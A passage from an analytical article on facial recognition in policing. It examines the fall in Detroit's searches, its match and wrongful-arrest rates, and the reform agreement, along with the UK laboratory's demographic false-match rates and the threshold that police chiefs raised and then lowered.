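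Falling crime is a weaker explanation for the drop in searches. The Detroit Board of Police Commissioners' *2023 Charter-Mandated Annual Report* (2024) records the fewest homicides since 1966. But police ran three facial recognition searches for murders in 2020 and three in 2025, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). Searches for aggravated assaults fell from 67 to three, and searches for robberies fell from 37 to three. It looks as though detectives kept using the tool for the most serious cases and largely stopped using it for the others.

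Detroit's police department has spent nothing on facial recognition since 2022, but it can use the Michigan State Police's system. The lack of spending is unlikely to have caused the fall in searches, since the department still ran 100 in 2023. Detroit police say their reports include searches that the state police run for them. BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count, and the state police quoted $1,000 for the records.

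The weekly reports cover only fulfilled requests. If they also gave the number that analysts refused, readers could tell whether the rules were blocking searches or detectives had stopped asking for them. Search counts from other Michigan forces, which use the same state system, would also help. If those counts held steady while Detroit's fell sharply, the cause was probably in Detroit.

### Less exposure to error, but not necessarily better review

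Running fewer searches protects innocent people even if reviewers are no better than before. In 2020, about 69 of Detroit's searches (60%) produced a possible match. In 2025, only one of nine searches produced a lead. If one in ten of these results were wrong in both years, about seven people would have come under mistaken suspicion in 2020 and probably nobody in 2025.

The share of searches that produced a lead fell too far for chance to explain. If the true rate were still 60%, the chance of getting one lead or none from nine searches would be about 0.4%. Reviewers may have become stricter, as the reforms intended, though stricter reviewers could also be rejecting correct candidates. Detectives may also have been submitting only their hardest cases, with worse pictures, and the two reports may define a match differently.

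Detroit police ran 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and one is known to have ended in a wrongful arrest. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would lead to about 0.1 wrongful arrests. There would most likely be none even if officers checked matches no better than before, so a lack of new wrongful arrests would not show that their checks had improved.

The official count of violations is no more informative, because it covers searches that break the rules and leaves out what detectives do with the results. The count was zero for 2025, but the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023) for late June also listed none for 2023 so far, four months after Woodruff's arrest. In August 2023, the police chief said that the line-up in her case had broken department policy. The department's mid-October report still listed no violations for the year.

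Detectives have also gone without leads that might have solved crimes. They ran 91 fewer searches in 2025 than in 2023, and at the 2020 match rate those searches would have produced about 55 possible matches. Some of those matches would have been wrong, and in other cases detectives will have found the culprit another way. Nobody has published how many crimes went unsolved for lack of these leads. The department could estimate the number by taking assaults and robberies where it had a usable picture of the culprit and comparing how many it solved before and after the reforms.

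Victoria Camille, a police commissioner, welcomes the fall in searches and wants police to keep the tool as a "last resort". Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, thinks there should be no searches. The police still call the software useful. Without figures for solved cases, neither they nor their critics can show how useful it was or how much the city lost by cutting back.

### A threshold raised and lowered in Britain

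The threshold change in Britain followed the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the Police National Database's algorithm. The table gives the percentage of searches for people not in the gallery that returned at least one false match.

| Person in the probe image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
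| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most candidates belong to the same group as the person sought, so false matches mostly affect people from that group whose pictures are in the gallery. Young people were also more exposed to false matches. At 0.80, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

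The measured rate for Black women was 9.9%, but only 60 took part, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% is far above the rate for white women.

The National Physical Laboratory also estimated who would appear at the top of these false lists if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as those arrested nationally. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the wrong first candidates, but only about 7% of arrests. White men would make up 29% of the wrong first candidates, but 69% of arrests. The real proportions may differ because the test gallery held equal numbers from each group.

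A higher threshold shrinks these gaps but makes the software miss more people in some groups than in others. At 0.90 nobody received a false match, but the software found only 83% of the Black men who were in the gallery, compared with 99% of the Asian men. It would therefore be less likely to produce a lead for a victim whose attacker was a Black man.

Police chiefs responded to the tests by raising the threshold, which reduced both false and successful matches, according to Biometric Update's report on the inspectorate's findings. They told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold later that month because of feedback from forces.

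The laboratory's figures make this reversal look hard to justify. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, 200 of them for people in the gallery, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 would lose about four correct matches. It would also cut the lists made up entirely of wrong people from about 105 to two. (The actual settings are secret, so these are only illustrations.)

Raising the threshold probably removed a larger share of correct matches in practice than in the laboratory. A blurred still of the right person scores lower than a sharp one, so a threshold that barely affects the laboratory's photographs could remove many correct matches from CCTV. The forces' complaints were therefore credible, but they were poor evidence of how many correct matches were lost, because an investigator who gets an empty list can't tell whether the threshold removed the culprit or a stranger. Inspectors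 later found that forces generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their performance, even at the lower setting.

In its defence, the Home Office says that people check every result, and its *Summary* adds that police reissued their guidance after the tests. Reviewers would have to reject about 98% of the lists that contain only wrong people to protect people as well as the higher threshold does in the example. Participants in White and colleagues' experiment rejected about 45%. British reviewers may do better, especially when the lookalikes are less convincing.

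Newer software could make the choice easier. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says the supplier had released better versions since the one police were using. The Home Office has instead bought the Idemia algorithm, which it says police can run at settings with no significant differences between groups.

### Who can undo a safeguard

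Once police chiefs raise the match threshold, it applies to every search, even when the operator is tired or the detective is sure of the suspect. Detroit's rules protect a suspect only if the detective looks for independent evidence and the supervisors refuse to proceed without it. However, those officers can use an alibi or a phone record to rule out an innocent person whose face scores above the threshold.

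The British setting was much easier to reverse. Police chiefs changed it twice in a short time, and few outsiders knew. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias about a year later and said it was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The APCC, which represents England and Wales's elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

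Detroit's police department may not weaken its new rules before June 2028. Until then, it must show the ACLU any changes it proposes, and Williams can ask a federal court to enforce the agreement. After that, the department will need only the police commissioners' approval to relax the rules.
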